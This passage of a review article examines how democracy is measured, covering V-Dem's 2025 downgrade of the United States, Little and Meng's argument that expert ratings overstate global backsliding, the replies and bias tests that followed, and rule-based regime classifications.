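The Institute has better support for a narrower claim about elected leaders in recent decades. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes its founder, Staffan Lindberg, as saying that Trump had achieved in one year what took Viktor Orbán about four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Narendra Modi about ten in Turkey and India. But the Institute's comparison starts from the American score for 2023, so it includes a fall of 0.04 in 2024, before Trump took office. The report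 also rounds up the fall in legislative constraints, from 0.86 to 0.61, from 29% to "one-third".

The four principal investigators who found the report's global conclusions overstated also object to its "inflated language", but they do not extend this criticism to the American data. They call the decline in the United States "the big story" of the year and attribute it mostly to reduced media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account.

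### Outside critics

Stelter (2026) reports in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* that right-wing critics sometimes dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded", because a foundation set up by the financier George Soros is one of its many funders. Others include the European Commission, the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation. We cannot tell from V-Dem's funders whether its experts judged Congress correctly. Stelter also points out that V-Dem still ranks the United States far above most countries on freedom of expression.

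A more relevant objection is that the experts are biased. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* raises it against Bright Line Watch, whose experts' rating fell from 60 to 56 after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts may have been worried about a president using force without congressional approval, or they may have marked democracy down because they disliked the operation. An overall rating cannot distinguish between these reasons. Bright Line Watch has studied expert bias. The objection also applies to V-Dem, although V-Dem asks more specific questions.

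V-Dem's Steering Committee explains that a considerable decline in an indicator typically means that several experts independently saw a change for the worse. One hostile expert is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, but most of the experts could have made the same error.

The ratings are some evidence against general hostility to Trump among the experts, because freedom of association fell by only 0.03 when they could have marked it down along with freedom of expression. The stable election ratings are not such evidence, since nobody asked the experts to update them.

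The ratings of political killings are harder to explain. The V-Dem Institute lists freedom from political killings among the civil liberties that deteriorated most, but the question covers only killings by the state or its agents that aim to eliminate political opponents. As evidence, the report cites at least 32 deaths in immigration custody in 2025, which do not obviously fit that definition, and two fatal shootings by immigration officers in Minnesota, which took place in 2026, after the year being rated. Experts may have known of other cases, read the question too broadly, or let later news affect their view of 2025.

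## The argument that expert ratings overstate democratic decline

If the news can affect how experts rate one country, frequent articles about democratic decline might make them rate every country more harshly. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argue that such a bias probably explains at least part of the recent fall in expert-coded scores. They looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgment to record, such as who won each election, and found little sign of it in the decade up to about 2020.

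The disputed decline is small when every country counts equally. Little and Meng quote the political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning, who in 2020 called the drop in expert-coded scores "minuscule" and well within V-Dem's margins of error.

### A near-minimal conception of democracy

Little and Meng use a "quasi-minimalist" conception of democracy, centred on free and fair elections whose losers accept the result. They think full democracy also requires checks and balances, free media and protection of rights, but these are harder to measure without judgment, so they include them only where they found usable data.

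They also focus on elections for a substantive reason. A leader who bans an opposition party, takes over television stations or puts loyalists in charge of counting votes usually wants to stay in office. If more leaders were doing such things successfully, incumbents should be losing less often. Election results could therefore show the effect of these methods even if nobody could count how often leaders used them.

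Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified experts with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote is objective in this sense, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair is not, because an expert has to decide, for example, whether irregularities were "largely unintentional". They calculate that V-Dem experts' ratings on the same question typically have a standard deviation of 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4.

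### What they counted

Most of the data come from National Elections Across Democracy and Autocracy (NELDA), which records facts about all elections from 1945 to 2020, and the Database of Political Institutions (DPI), which covers parties, elections and legislatures. Little and Meng also extended data on constitutional rules that Meng had assembled for an earlier book. Data on leaders' attempts to evade term limits come from the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and her colleagues, and data on journalists jailed or killed for their work come from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). Little and Meng used every country in each collection and started their graphs in 1980 where the data allowed.

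| Fact recorded | Source | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's party lost the last election | NELDA | More common until 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winner's share of presidential votes or legislative seats | DPI | Generally falling since 1980 |
| Ruling party's years in power, capped at 20 | DPI | Roughly constant |
| Executive controls every lawmaking house | DPI | Over 70% of countries before 1990, about 55% around 2010 after a slight rise |
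| Several parties compete and win, on a scale from 1 to 7 | DPI | Rising |
| Opposition may compete and voters have a choice, from 0 to 1 | NELDA | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Suspended elections, extended terms and boycotts | NELDA | Rare and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Meng's data | More common after the Cold War, flat or slightly rising since |
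| Attempts to evade term limits | Versteeg's data, 2000–2018 | No clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | CPJ, 1992–2021 | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | CPJ, 1992–2021 | Falling since about 2008 |

Countries do not vote every year, so for each year Little and Meng used the latest election in NELDA if it had taken place within the previous six years. The data on term limits include informal manoeuvres, such as getting a court to reinterpret the constitution. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34. All 60 attempts were in authoritarian or hybrid regimes.

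The rise in the number of jailed journalists is the one clearly bad trend of the past decade, although it began around 2000. Fewer journalists are being murdered, but the reason is unclear. Dictators may have become less brutal, as Little and Meng suggest, but journalists may also have stopped taking risks.

### The combined index

Little and Meng summarize the trends by converting twelve variables to a scale from 0 to 1 and taking their unweighted average. They leave out the counts of journalists because these start later and are zero for most countries in most years.

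The codebook in the supplement to *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion* gives the formula for each component of the index. Suppose a country's president won 55% of the vote, its governing parties hold 60% of the seats, and its ruling party took office two years ago by beating the incumbent. The country scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 for the presidential vote, 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for seats and 1 − 2/20 = 0.90 for time in office. If the other nine components are all 1, its overall score is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.90 + 9)/12, or about 0.90.

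If the ruling party then won re-election, the component for incumbent losses would drop from 1 to 0 and the score would fall by 0.083, whether the party had governed well or rigged the count. If the government instead kept opposition leaders off the ballot, one of the three items in the multiparty component would drop to 0 and the score would fall by 0.028. A single country's score would therefore fall three times as much after an honest re-election as after the government barred opposition leaders from running.

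This matters less for a world average. If the share of governments that deserve re-election stays about the same, a rise in incumbent victories is a reason to suspect that elections have become less fair. Little and Meng intend the index only for such overall trends, and in their rejoinder to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they repeat that nobody should use it as a democracy score for individual countries.

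### How the trends compare

V-Dem's EDI, Freedom House's score and the observable index all rose steeply at the end of the Cold War. After 2000, the two expert-coded measures rose a little further and then declined modestly, while the observable index generally kept rising, though more slowly, and was near its peak in 2020. When the rejoinder rescales each measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the observable index is mostly flat, with a slight dip in its last years. Little and Meng themselves say that the differences "are not especially dramatic".

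A flat average could hide many countries getting worse if as many others were improving. Little and Meng therefore compared each country's average over five years with its average over the previous five. On all three measures, they found fewer large changes in either direction in recent periods than in earlier ones. They also found that the observable index had been roughly flat for 20 years among both democracies and autocracies.

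Weighting countries by population makes the result less clear. The weighted observable index declines noticeably from about 2018, but it also fluctuates a lot because a single election in India can move it. Without India and China, the weighted trend looks much like the unweighted one.

In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, a comment on the paper, Daniel Treisman agrees that leaders have not been entrenching themselves more effectively than before. The evidence for the observable trends up to 2020 therefore seems fairly solid, though it can't show what happened afterwards, including in the United States in 2025. Explaining why the expert ratings fell is harder.

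### Explanation one: a bias that changes over time

Little and Meng offer two formal models. In the first, something affects the information of all experts at once, such as a surge in reporting about democratic decline. The result is a version of the shared error that V-Dem's measurement model cannot remove:

change in average score = real change + change in shared error

The scores alone cannot show how much each term contributed to a decline.

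Little and Meng suggest several reasons why experts might have become harsher. Mobile phones and social media make abuses easier to document, so experts may see more of them even if governments commit no more than before. Experts' standards may also have risen, and the people who volunteer to rate countries may be unusually worried about democracy. Experts who worry about democracy at home may want to see the same pattern in the countries they rate. Little and Meng are thinking particularly of the United States, where they say many experts live. V-Dem's preference for local experts limits this effect, although American news coverage can still influence experts in other countries.

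Experts who knew about these influences could try to correct for them and so avoid the bias. Little and Meng doubt that experts would fully succeed, because research on many other subjects has found that people adjust poorly when they see an unrepresentative selection of cases.

Little and Meng's argument has a precedent in the study of human rights. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitoring groups had become better at finding abuses, so people who coded reports of abuse had in effect become stricter. His model allows standards to change over time, but it needs some variables that the change does not affect. Little and Meng want to use election results in a similar way.

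The model does not predict how large the shared error is, when it changed or even its direction. A wave of reassuring news would make experts too lenient and hide a real decline. The case for harsher standards therefore depends on other evidence, and Little and Meng point to the growth in coverage:

- A database of events related to democratic erosion contains many more for later years than for 2000, with a peak in 2019. The average number per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018.
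- *New York Times* articles that mention "democratic backsliding" or "democratic erosion" jumped around 2008 and rose even higher in the 2010s, before falling between 2020 and 2021.
- Academic publications that use these terms have multiplied, while "democratic transition" has become less common.

Coverage grew much faster than expert scores fell, so Little and Meng infer that more intense reporting explains at least part of the growth. That seems plausible, but it shows only that experts had more alarming material to read, not that the material changed their ratings. Little and Meng acknowledge in the rejoinder that they did not test for bias directly. The event counts are also weak evidence of a change in reporting. The events come from students' case studies, and the supplement to *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion* warns that the early version of the database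 is most complete for recent years.

The best example of odd expert judgment that Little and Meng give comes from Polity, which gave the United States +5 in 2020, the same score as Somalia and Haiti. An earlier cut to +8 had already put the country below its score from before women could vote. Little and Meng reasonably find these scores hard to believe, but a strange decision by a few coders at one small organisation doesn't show that thousands of V-Dem's experts share their bias.

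### Explanation two: subtler methods

In the second model, a leader chooses between blatant violations of democracy, such as banning a party, and subtle ones, such as steering broadcasting licences to friends. Leaders might switch to subtle methods if the penalty for being seen as undemocratic rose, or if they got better at using such methods. Experts can notice some subtle violations that observable measures miss, so this switch would make expert-coded scores fall relative to observable ones, as they did.

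Little and Meng find both versions doubtful. A higher penalty should reduce violations overall, because it gives leaders more reason to avoid them, and they see little evidence that penalties have risen. If leaders had become more skilful, they should be winning elections more often and by larger margins, which the election data do not show. Little and Meng accept that methods have changed, but this does not have to mean more backsliding. According to the political scientist Milan Svolik, takeovers by elected leaders accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s, when coups made up most of the rest, and for about 90% more recently.

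Little and Meng acknowledge that a steady rate of incumbent losses does not rule out a decline in the fairness of elections, because the rate also depends on how popular incumbents are. Suppose that incumbents lost 35% of elections in one decade, then became less popular and would have lost 45% of fair elections in the next. If manipulation saved them in 10% of elections, the observed rate would stay at 35% while elections became less fair. Little and Meng know of no evidence that this happened.

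In Turkey, the observable index probably did miss subtle methods of weakening democracy. Seven of its twelve components did not vary between 2000 and 2020. These included suffrage, term limits and the competitiveness of legislative and executive elections.

### What they conclude

Little and Meng conclude that the evidence does not clearly support the claim of a massive global decline in democracy. They say that their study does not prove the usual account of global decline wrong, and they think Hungary and Venezuela have backslid. They cannot rule out that the world is becoming less democratic only in ways that take judgment to detect, but they write that "this claim is not justified by existing evidence".

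They call it an "extraordinary claim" and put the burden of proof on those who make it. This seems too strong, because if elected leaders now cause most breakdowns, it would not be extraordinary for much of the damage to be gradual and hard to count. It would be more surprising if such damage were widespread but did not help incumbents win, and this is the better reason to ask for more evidence.

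Requiring countable facts to change before accepting that democracy has declined reduces false alarms, but makes it more likely that a real decline will be missed.

### When the people gaining power do not run for office

Little and Meng's strongest argument against democratic decline through subtle methods assumes that the people undermining democracy want to win elections. Presidents and prime ministers usually do, but a company whose AI systems draft laws, allocate budgets and advise every ministry may not. If both main parties depended on that company, it could gain power whichever party won. Incumbents would still lose about a third of elections, parliament would stay competitive and the constitution would keep its term limits, so all twelve components could stay level.

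The result would be different if a ruling party used AI to stay in office, for example by targeting voters with propaganda that its opponents could not match. The party's victories would eventually lower the index, although a few wins would look the same as ordinary popularity.

Experts might notice the company's influence and lower their ratings. But if newspapers were also publishing many warnings about AI and democracy, a shared bias would produce the same pattern of falling expert scores and unchanged counts. Election results could not separate the two explanations, because neither implies that incumbents would win more often. Researchers would need facts about who makes the decisions. Little and Meng similarly suggest asking experts to record what percentage of the media the state owns.

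## Replies to the argument and tests of expert bias

*PS: Political Science & Politics* published several replies in the same issue as Little and Meng's article. Some critics argued that the observable indicators were too crude and incomplete to contradict expert ratings. Others looked for signs that experts had become harsher and reported finding none. Most of the critics who ran such tests help produce expert ratings, which gives them a stake in the result but also access to experts whom outsiders would struggle to survey.

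### Crude scales and missing data

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) compares the observable index with V-Dem's EDI for all countries from 1980 to 2020. Its ten authors include several leaders of V-Dem. The two indices had a correlation of 0.56 where the EDI was below 0.4, but only 0.16 in more democratic countries, where the EDI was 0.4 or higher.

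This is partly because many of the observable indicators have a top score that is easy to reach. The scale for legislative competition runs from 1 to 7, and a country gets a 7 if its largest party wins less than 75% of the seats. A ruling party could rig elections to raise its share of seats from 52% to 74% and the country would still get a 7, although the separate indicator for that share would get worse. Knutsen and colleagues found that, for eight of the twelve indicators, EDI scores varied more among countries with the top value than among countries with any other value.

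They also object to the missing data. The median country-year lacks two of the twelve indicators, and 43% lack at least three. Country-years with gaps tend to be less democratic by V-Dem's measure and are more likely to have declined over the previous five years.

Gaps of this kind can hide a decline. Suppose two countries score 0.9 and two score 0.5, for an average of 0.70. If one of the lower-scoring countries falls to 0.3 and drops out of the data, the average rises to 0.77 for the remaining three, even though no country has improved and one has become worse.

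Knutsen and colleagues do not give a corrected world trend, so their article shows which way the gaps distort the average but not by how much. The effect may be modest. Little and Meng point out that Daniel Weitzel and three co-authors, two of whom also helped write the critique, found an almost identical trend using different observable data and a more sophisticated method.

Some country scores are plainly wrong. China gets a perfect 1 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when its EDI was 0.10. Only four of the twelve indicators had data for China, and its 1982 constitution had introduced term limits. When Xi Jinping removed them in 2018, the score fell to 0.75. Turkey's highest score, 0.95, is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

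Little and Meng meant the index to measure only world trends, but Knutsen and colleagues question how indicators that fail to describe countries could describe the world. Averaging over many countries removes errors that are as often too high as too low, but it can't remove errors that mostly run in one direction. An autocracy that adopts term limits for show raises the average. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, adopted term limits while he was centralizing power. Little and Meng themselves note that autocracies with parties, legislatures and courts look more democratic on most measures and last longer than other autocracies.

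Knutsen and colleagues go further and call the distinction between objective and subjective indicators exaggerated. In NELDA, the election database behind several observable indicators, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% on the hardest question. Little and Meng find this objection puzzling, because V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables from expert-coded ones, and its measurement model assumes that only the expert-coded ones contain noise. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because two coders who disagree about whether a party boycotted an election are less likely to drift in the same direction for ten years than two experts who judge whether the press is free.

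A better argument is that observable indicators can also become less accurate over time. Researchers once looked for election fraud in the digits of reported vote counts, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. After this method became public, officials could avoid detection by choosing the digits at random. Similarly, leaders who know that observers count banned parties and extreme election results can concentrate power through methods that nobody counts.

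### Rights that are hard to count

Gorokhovskaia (2024), a research director at Freedom House, replied on its behalf in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. She argues that counts of murdered and jailed journalists can give a false picture. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 killings of journalists in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, which looks like an improvement, but independent Russian media now exist only abroad. In Nicaragua, it counted two journalists murdered since 1993 and two in prison. Yet in 2021 alone, the government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper. Freedom House gave Nicaragua 0 out of 4 for media freedom.

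Freedom House's average score fell from about 62 out of 100 in the years 2002 to 2008 to 57.9 in 2022. Its scores for elections stayed roughly level over the period and rose slightly between 2006 and 2015. The decline came mainly from lower scores for freedom of expression and belief, the rule of law, and freedom of association. Freedom House therefore agrees with Little and Meng about elections and disagrees with them mainly about rights.

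Little and Meng argued that if leaders were weakening rights successfully, they should be staying in power longer. Gorokhovskaia answers that attacks on rights do lasting harm even when they fail to keep a leader in office, as in Brazil, where violence followed President Jair Bolsonaro's defeat in 2022. Her point is a good reason to measure rights separately from election results, but it doesn't show that experts measure them consistently over time.

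In response to concerns about bias, Gorokhovskaia points out that 72% of Freedom House's analysts in 2022 lived outside the United States, and that analysts need evidence of real events before they can change a score. This rule should stop analysts from lowering a score because of a general mood. It is less effective at preventing lower scores that result from better reporting, which gives analysts more evidence of abuses even if governments behave no worse than before.

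### Looking for harsher ratings in V-Dem's data

Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that if all experts had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Where it fell, experts most often lowered their ratings of free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society, and least often their ratings of elections.

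This is good evidence against a large, general shift in standards, but weaker evidence against a small one. If pessimism lowered every country's score by 0.02, hardly any of the individual declines would be statistically significant, but the world average would still fall by 0.02. That matters because the disputed decline is itself small.

They also checked whether countries' scores had begun to move together. The average yearly change in the EDI was tiny, and the changes varied more between countries than in the past. But a bias that lowered every score by the same amount would not affect how much the changes vary. If three countries change by −0.02, 0 and +0.02, and pessimism lowers each change by 0.01, the changes become −0.03, −0.01 and +0.01, which are just as far apart.

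V-Dem lets experts revise their earlier ratings when they return for a new update. Knutsen and colleagues expected experts who had grown more pessimistic to lower their earlier ratings. They compared the ratings in the 2019 and 2023 releases for the 23 expert-coded indicators that they counted in the EDI. Fewer than 1.4% of the experts had changed their scores for any indicator, and the changes were not consistently downward.

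This shows that revisions did not create the decline, but it provides little evidence about whether new ratings are biased. The false decline that Little and Meng suspect would occur if experts rated new years more strictly and left their old ratings unchanged. If they also lowered their old ratings to match, the ratings for every year would fall together and show no false decline.

Knutsen and colleagues also checked how much experts disagreed with one another. They found no systematic pattern in disagreement about election boycotts, a fairly factual matter. When asked whether elections were free and fair overall, experts disagreed most about recent years and about less democratic countries. This is a reason to prefer narrow questions to broad ones, but Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is only a weak sign of bias.

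One reply to the claim of expert bias is that real events may have caused both the lower ratings and the academic publications about backsliding. The number of countries with a lower EDI than ten years earlier began to rise around 2000, well before large numbers of academics started writing about backsliding. However, experts sometimes give ratings for earlier years. Someone who joined V-Dem in 2018 could have rated the years since 2005 after reading a decade of alarming articles.

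V-Dem's *Methodology v16* refers readers to a 2024 paper by Tetteh and Edgell for a detailed analysis of how plausible it is that experts' errors change over time.

### Are the most engaged experts more pessimistic?

Researchers at Bright Line Watch founded the project out of concern about threats to American democracy, so they had a personal reason to take the accusation seriously. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 waves of the project's surveys to compare groups of political scientists whose ratings should differ if pessimism affects how they rate. The project invites about 10,000 political scientists to each wave, and between 500 and 1,000 usually respond.

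Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested whether worried experts were more likely to volunteer for surveys. If they were, experts who answered repeatedly should have given lower ratings than those who answered once, but the researchers found no such pattern. They also expected experts who spent more time around alarming news to be more pessimistic, and tested this in October 2022 by comparing experts' use of Twitter (now X). Experts who did not use Twitter rated American democracy 65 out of 100 on average. Those who used it but seldom wrote about American democracy gave 68, and those who wrote about it at least once a week gave 66. The weekly writers were more pessimistic than the other users about the next five and ten years, but not significantly more pessimistic than non-users.

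In mid-2023 they added questions about V-Dem that they had designed with Little and Meng. Of the 544 political scientists who answered, 44 had rated countries for V-Dem and another 16 had received an invitation but not taken part. All the respondents had already rated the United States and six of twelve other countries. The experts V-Dem had invited gave higher average ratings than the rest for 12 of the 13 countries. Those willing to work for V-Dem gave higher ratings than those unwilling for all 13. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from the suspected bias.

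These comparisons make it unlikely that V-Dem or Bright Line Watch attracts unusually gloomy political scientists. They can't show whether the whole profession became gloomier, because that would have lowered every group's ratings together. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their surveys began only in 2017, when the bias might already have existed. Few of their respondents had rated the same country for both projects, so the researchers could not check the V-Dem ratings directly.

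They therefore also compared experts' ratings with the public's. Experts consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher, and the gap was widest in mid-2023. So experts did not become more pessimistic relative to ordinary Americans. But the public reads the news too, and may have become more pessimistic for the same reasons.

Across 30 principles of democracy, the experts' assessments correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters throughout the period, while their agreement with Republicans fell sharply between 2019 and late 2020. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues think the experts probably lean Democratic, but consider it possible that Democrats judged more accurately than Republicans.

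Forecasts allow a stricter test than ratings because they can be checked against what happened. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares experts by how many surveys they had completed. Those with only one or two were the most pessimistic and least accurate, while those with ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate. But an expert can be too pessimistic about the future and still describe the past correctly, and Bright Line Watch notes that these results cannot be used to directly evaluate Little and Meng's claim.

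### An experiment with V-Dem's experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, asked whether pessimism about the world makes V-Dem's experts more pessimistic about the countries they rate. They registered most of their analyses in advance to avoid choosing convenient ones afterwards. Of 1,681 eligible experts, 334 completed their survey in 2024. Experts on countries in decline were no more likely to take part than other experts.

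Most of the experts were pessimistic about democracy worldwide. Some 88% thought it had declined over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next. Those who were more pessimistic about the world tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the most and least pessimistic about the world differed by 0.35 in their view of their own country, even after controlling for country. But this doesn't show that pessimism about the world biased their view of their own country, since an expert on Hungary, for example, might be judging the world by Hungary.

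To test which opinion influenced the other, Marquardt and colleagues asked roughly half of the experts about the world first and the rest about their own country first. If thinking about the world makes experts more pessimistic about their own country, the first group should rate their own country's trend lower. The first group's average rating was 0.31, and the other group's was 0.35. The difference of −0.04 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.02).

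One step on the answer scale, such as from "slightly declined" to "stayed the same", equals 0.25. The experiment therefore makes an average effect of more than about half a step unlikely. It could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers calculated that they had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05.

Marquardt and colleagues also asked experts about recent trends in their country's restaurants. Experts who had first thought about world democracy were less positive about these trends, by a statistically significant 0.08. The researchers take this as a sign that experts keep their professional judgments separate from their mood. That reading seems too generous, because the effects on experts' views of restaurants and of democracy did not differ significantly.

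The experiment was also mild. It reminded experts of the world's troubles but told them nothing new, a weakness Anne Meng pointed out to the researchers. And it tested only whether experts' views of the world affect their views of one country. Years of alarming articles could make an expert's standards stricter without first changing the expert's view of the world.

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' opinions with how these experts had changed their V-Dem ratings between 2012 and 2023. The table gives the estimated difference between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic experts, as a share of a question's scale.

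| Opinion about | All V-Dem questions | Questions in the LDI | Eight especially vague or general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country, past decade | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| World, past decade | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| World, next decade | 2% | 5% | 3% (not significant) |

Experts' ratings were more closely related to their views of their own country than to their views of the world, as they should be if experts rate what they see there. But the link between ratings and views of the world's past decade was strongest for the vague questions, which Little had helped to choose and where bias should most easily affect the ratings.

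The researchers conclude that pessimism about the world plays a minor role at most. That seems right for a single rating, but a bias that small could still matter for the world average, because the average decline was also small. In this sample, ratings on the LDI's questions fell by only about 3% of the scale between 2012 and 2023. The experts' average view of the world's past decade was 0.18, where 0.5 would be neutral. Multiplying the gap of 0.32 by the 9% in the table gives 2.9%, so if pessimism about the world had caused the whole association, it would account for nearly all of the average fall. The study does not show that it did, and experts' opinions about the world may just as well follow from what they saw at home.

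### Language models as outside raters

All of these tests compare experts with other people or with themselves. An independent rater with constant standards would be more useful. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) tested two candidates, the large language models GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama-3.1 from Meta, both since superseded. They gave each model 53 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries for the year 2023. The exercise cost less than €150.

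When the experts agreed with one another about a country, the models gave it almost the same rating as the experts. For other countries, GPT-4o tended to give lower ratings than the experts and Llama-3.1 higher ones. Across all countries, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.28 points below the experts', and Llama-3.1's averaged 0.5 points above. Llama-3.1 rated 97% of countries higher than the experts did. The average of the two models' ratings was close to the experts', but that may be luck, since nobody could have known beforehand that their errors would cancel out.

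A researcher using only GPT-4o might have concluded that the experts were too lenient, while one using only Llama-3.1 might have concluded that they were too harsh. Weidmann and colleagues also covered only one year, so they could not test whether experts' standards had changed. Even a model that applied the same standards every year would have learned about politics from published texts, including the alarming articles that may have influenced the experts.

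### Where the two sides agree and disagree

In their rejoinder, Little and Meng observe that no reply disputes their main finding, that electoral competition did not decline in the decade they studied. Both sides accept that democracy is declining in some countries, and that the global decline looks larger with a broader definition of democracy, with expert ratings, or with more weight on populous countries.

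Little and Meng praise the tests of bias but say none of them directly tests for a change in experts' standards over time. They compare the problem to research on cause and effect without experiments, where researchers can rule out many alternative explanations and still miss one they have not thought of. They are right, but this also means no test of this kind could fully clear the experts. A direct test would require knowing the true level of democracy in each year, which nobody can observe.

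Despite this uncertainty, Knutsen and colleagues write that the balance of evidence "clearly indicates" a recent global decline, but Little and Meng think the evidence falls well short of what political scientists usually demand. They also ask why leaders who weaken rights do not stay in office longer. Perhaps leaders are not trying to subvert democracy more often than before. Attempts to get around term limits peaked in 2006, before most scholars took an interest in backsliding. Or perhaps more leaders are trying, and voters are punishing them for it. In that case, the experts could be right about the attacks on rights while Little and Meng are right about the elections.

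The tests justify more confidence in large declines in particular countries than in a small decline in the world average. In the United States, the rating of whether Congress would investigate executive misconduct fell by 35% of its scale in two years. That is about three times the largest difference Marquardt and colleagues found between experts with the gloomiest and most cheerful views of the world. Pessimism about the world could hardly explain a drop this large, although hostility to a particular president might explain some of it.

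All of these researchers tested whether experts were too harsh. An expert who had overlooked a real change would show no sign of pessimism and so would pass every test.

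## Measures built on observable facts and events

Nobody can show directly that experts' standards have stayed the same, so some researchers try to rely on experts less. They classify countries by fixed rules, use facts about elections to predict the scores experts would have given, or record individual events such as arrests and court rulings. All three approaches still require judgment, but researchers often make those judgments before they look at a particular country.

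### The alternation rule

Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996), in *Classifying Political Regimes*, divided countries into democracies and dictatorships using only facts that anyone could observe. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, extended the classification to 199 countries and the years 1946 to 2008. A country counts as a democracy if it passes all four tests:

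- voters choose the chief executive, directly or through a body that they elected;
- voters elect the legislature;
- more than one party competes;
- power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office.

The last test is the alternation rule, which uses later events to judge earlier years. Until a government loses an election, Cheibub and colleagues cannot tell whether it is a popular government that would accept defeat or one that holds elections only while it is sure of winning. Malaysia's ruling party won absolute majorities in the first two elections after independence in 1957, but not in the third, in 1969. The government then declared a state of emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the constitution, so Malaysia counts as a dictatorship even before 1969. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost the 1993 election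 and let the opposition take over, so Japan counts as a democracy for the whole period.

Botswana fitted neither pattern. By 2009 it had held eight multiparty elections, which most analysts considered free and fair, and the same party had won them all by wide margins. Cheibub and colleagues coded Botswana as a dictatorship but flagged the coding as a possible mistake so that users could change it. In their data, 11.9% of country-years are dictatorships only because of the alternation rule.

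In 2024 Botswana's ruling party lost a national election for the first time and handed over power. Because of that result, the rule also classifies Botswana as a democracy in earlier years, including 2010, back to the last major change in its electoral rules.

Alvarez and colleagues defend their caution by calculating that ruling parties with more than two thirds of the seats went on to lose power through an election in only 12.1% of cases. They infer that treating such countries as dictatorships should be right about seven times out of eight. But very popular parties seldom lose in real democracies either, so the figure is weak evidence about how many dominant parties would refuse to leave office.

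With only two categories, the classification also cannot show a democracy weakening gradually. The United States still passed all four tests in 2025, when V-Dem's LDI for the country fell by 0.18. Cheibub and colleagues think finer scales have worse problems, and they see little sense in calling one dictatorship more democratic than another. In 1978, for example, Freedom House improved China's political rights rating from 7 to 6, although China had no contested elections before or after. Their position is fair for research on the effects of contested elections.

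### Other classifications by rule

*A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*, by Boix, Miller and Rosato, avoids some of the alternation rule's awkward classifications. It counts a country as democratic if its executive answers to voters or to an elected legislature, its elections are free and fair, and a majority of adult men can vote. It treats a change of governing party as strong evidence of fair elections, but as neither necessary nor sufficient.

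Boix and colleagues therefore coded Sweden as democratic between 1933 and 1976, when the government never changed hands through an election. They also coded South Africa as democratic after 1994, whereas Cheibub and colleagues coded it as a dictatorship because the African National Congress had never lost. Cheibub and colleagues counted Kyrgyzstan as a democracy in 2005 and 2006, after the opposition took power, but Boix and colleagues did not, because the change involved violence, the new president ruled oppressively, and fraud marred the 2009 election.

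These answers seem more sensible, but reaching them requires judging whether fraud or abuse of state power explains a party's long rule. Boix and colleagues consult election observers' reports and, for recent cases, the country reports of Freedom House and Polity. Their measure therefore relies on expert judgment in exactly the cases where the simple rules give no clear answer. Their latest release, *Boix-Miller-Rosato Dichotomous Coding of Democracy, 1800-2020* (2022), covers 222 countries.

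Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius (2015), in *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy*, keep to observable facts but use seven levels instead of two categories:

- 0: no elections;
- 1: elections with one party or none;
- 2: multiparty elections for the legislature;
- 3: multiparty elections for the legislature and the executive;
- 4: these elections are at least minimally competitive;
- 5: all men or all women can also vote;
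- 6: all adults can vote.

A country reaches a level only if it also meets the conditions of every level below it. Before 1919, Germany had competitive elections for its legislature and let all men vote, but its chancellor answered to the emperor. It belongs at level 2 because wide suffrage cannot make up for an unelected executive. Switzerland gets Polity's highest score from 1848, but on this scale it belongs at level 5 until 1971, when women gained the vote.

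Each level of the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy has a definite meaning, unlike a Freedom House total of 73. But a country at level 6 stays there however much its government harasses journalists or weakens the courts, as long as elections remain minimally competitive. Skaaning and colleagues deliberately leave out civil liberties and limits on the executive, and suggest that other researchers could add a condition such as respect for political liberties.

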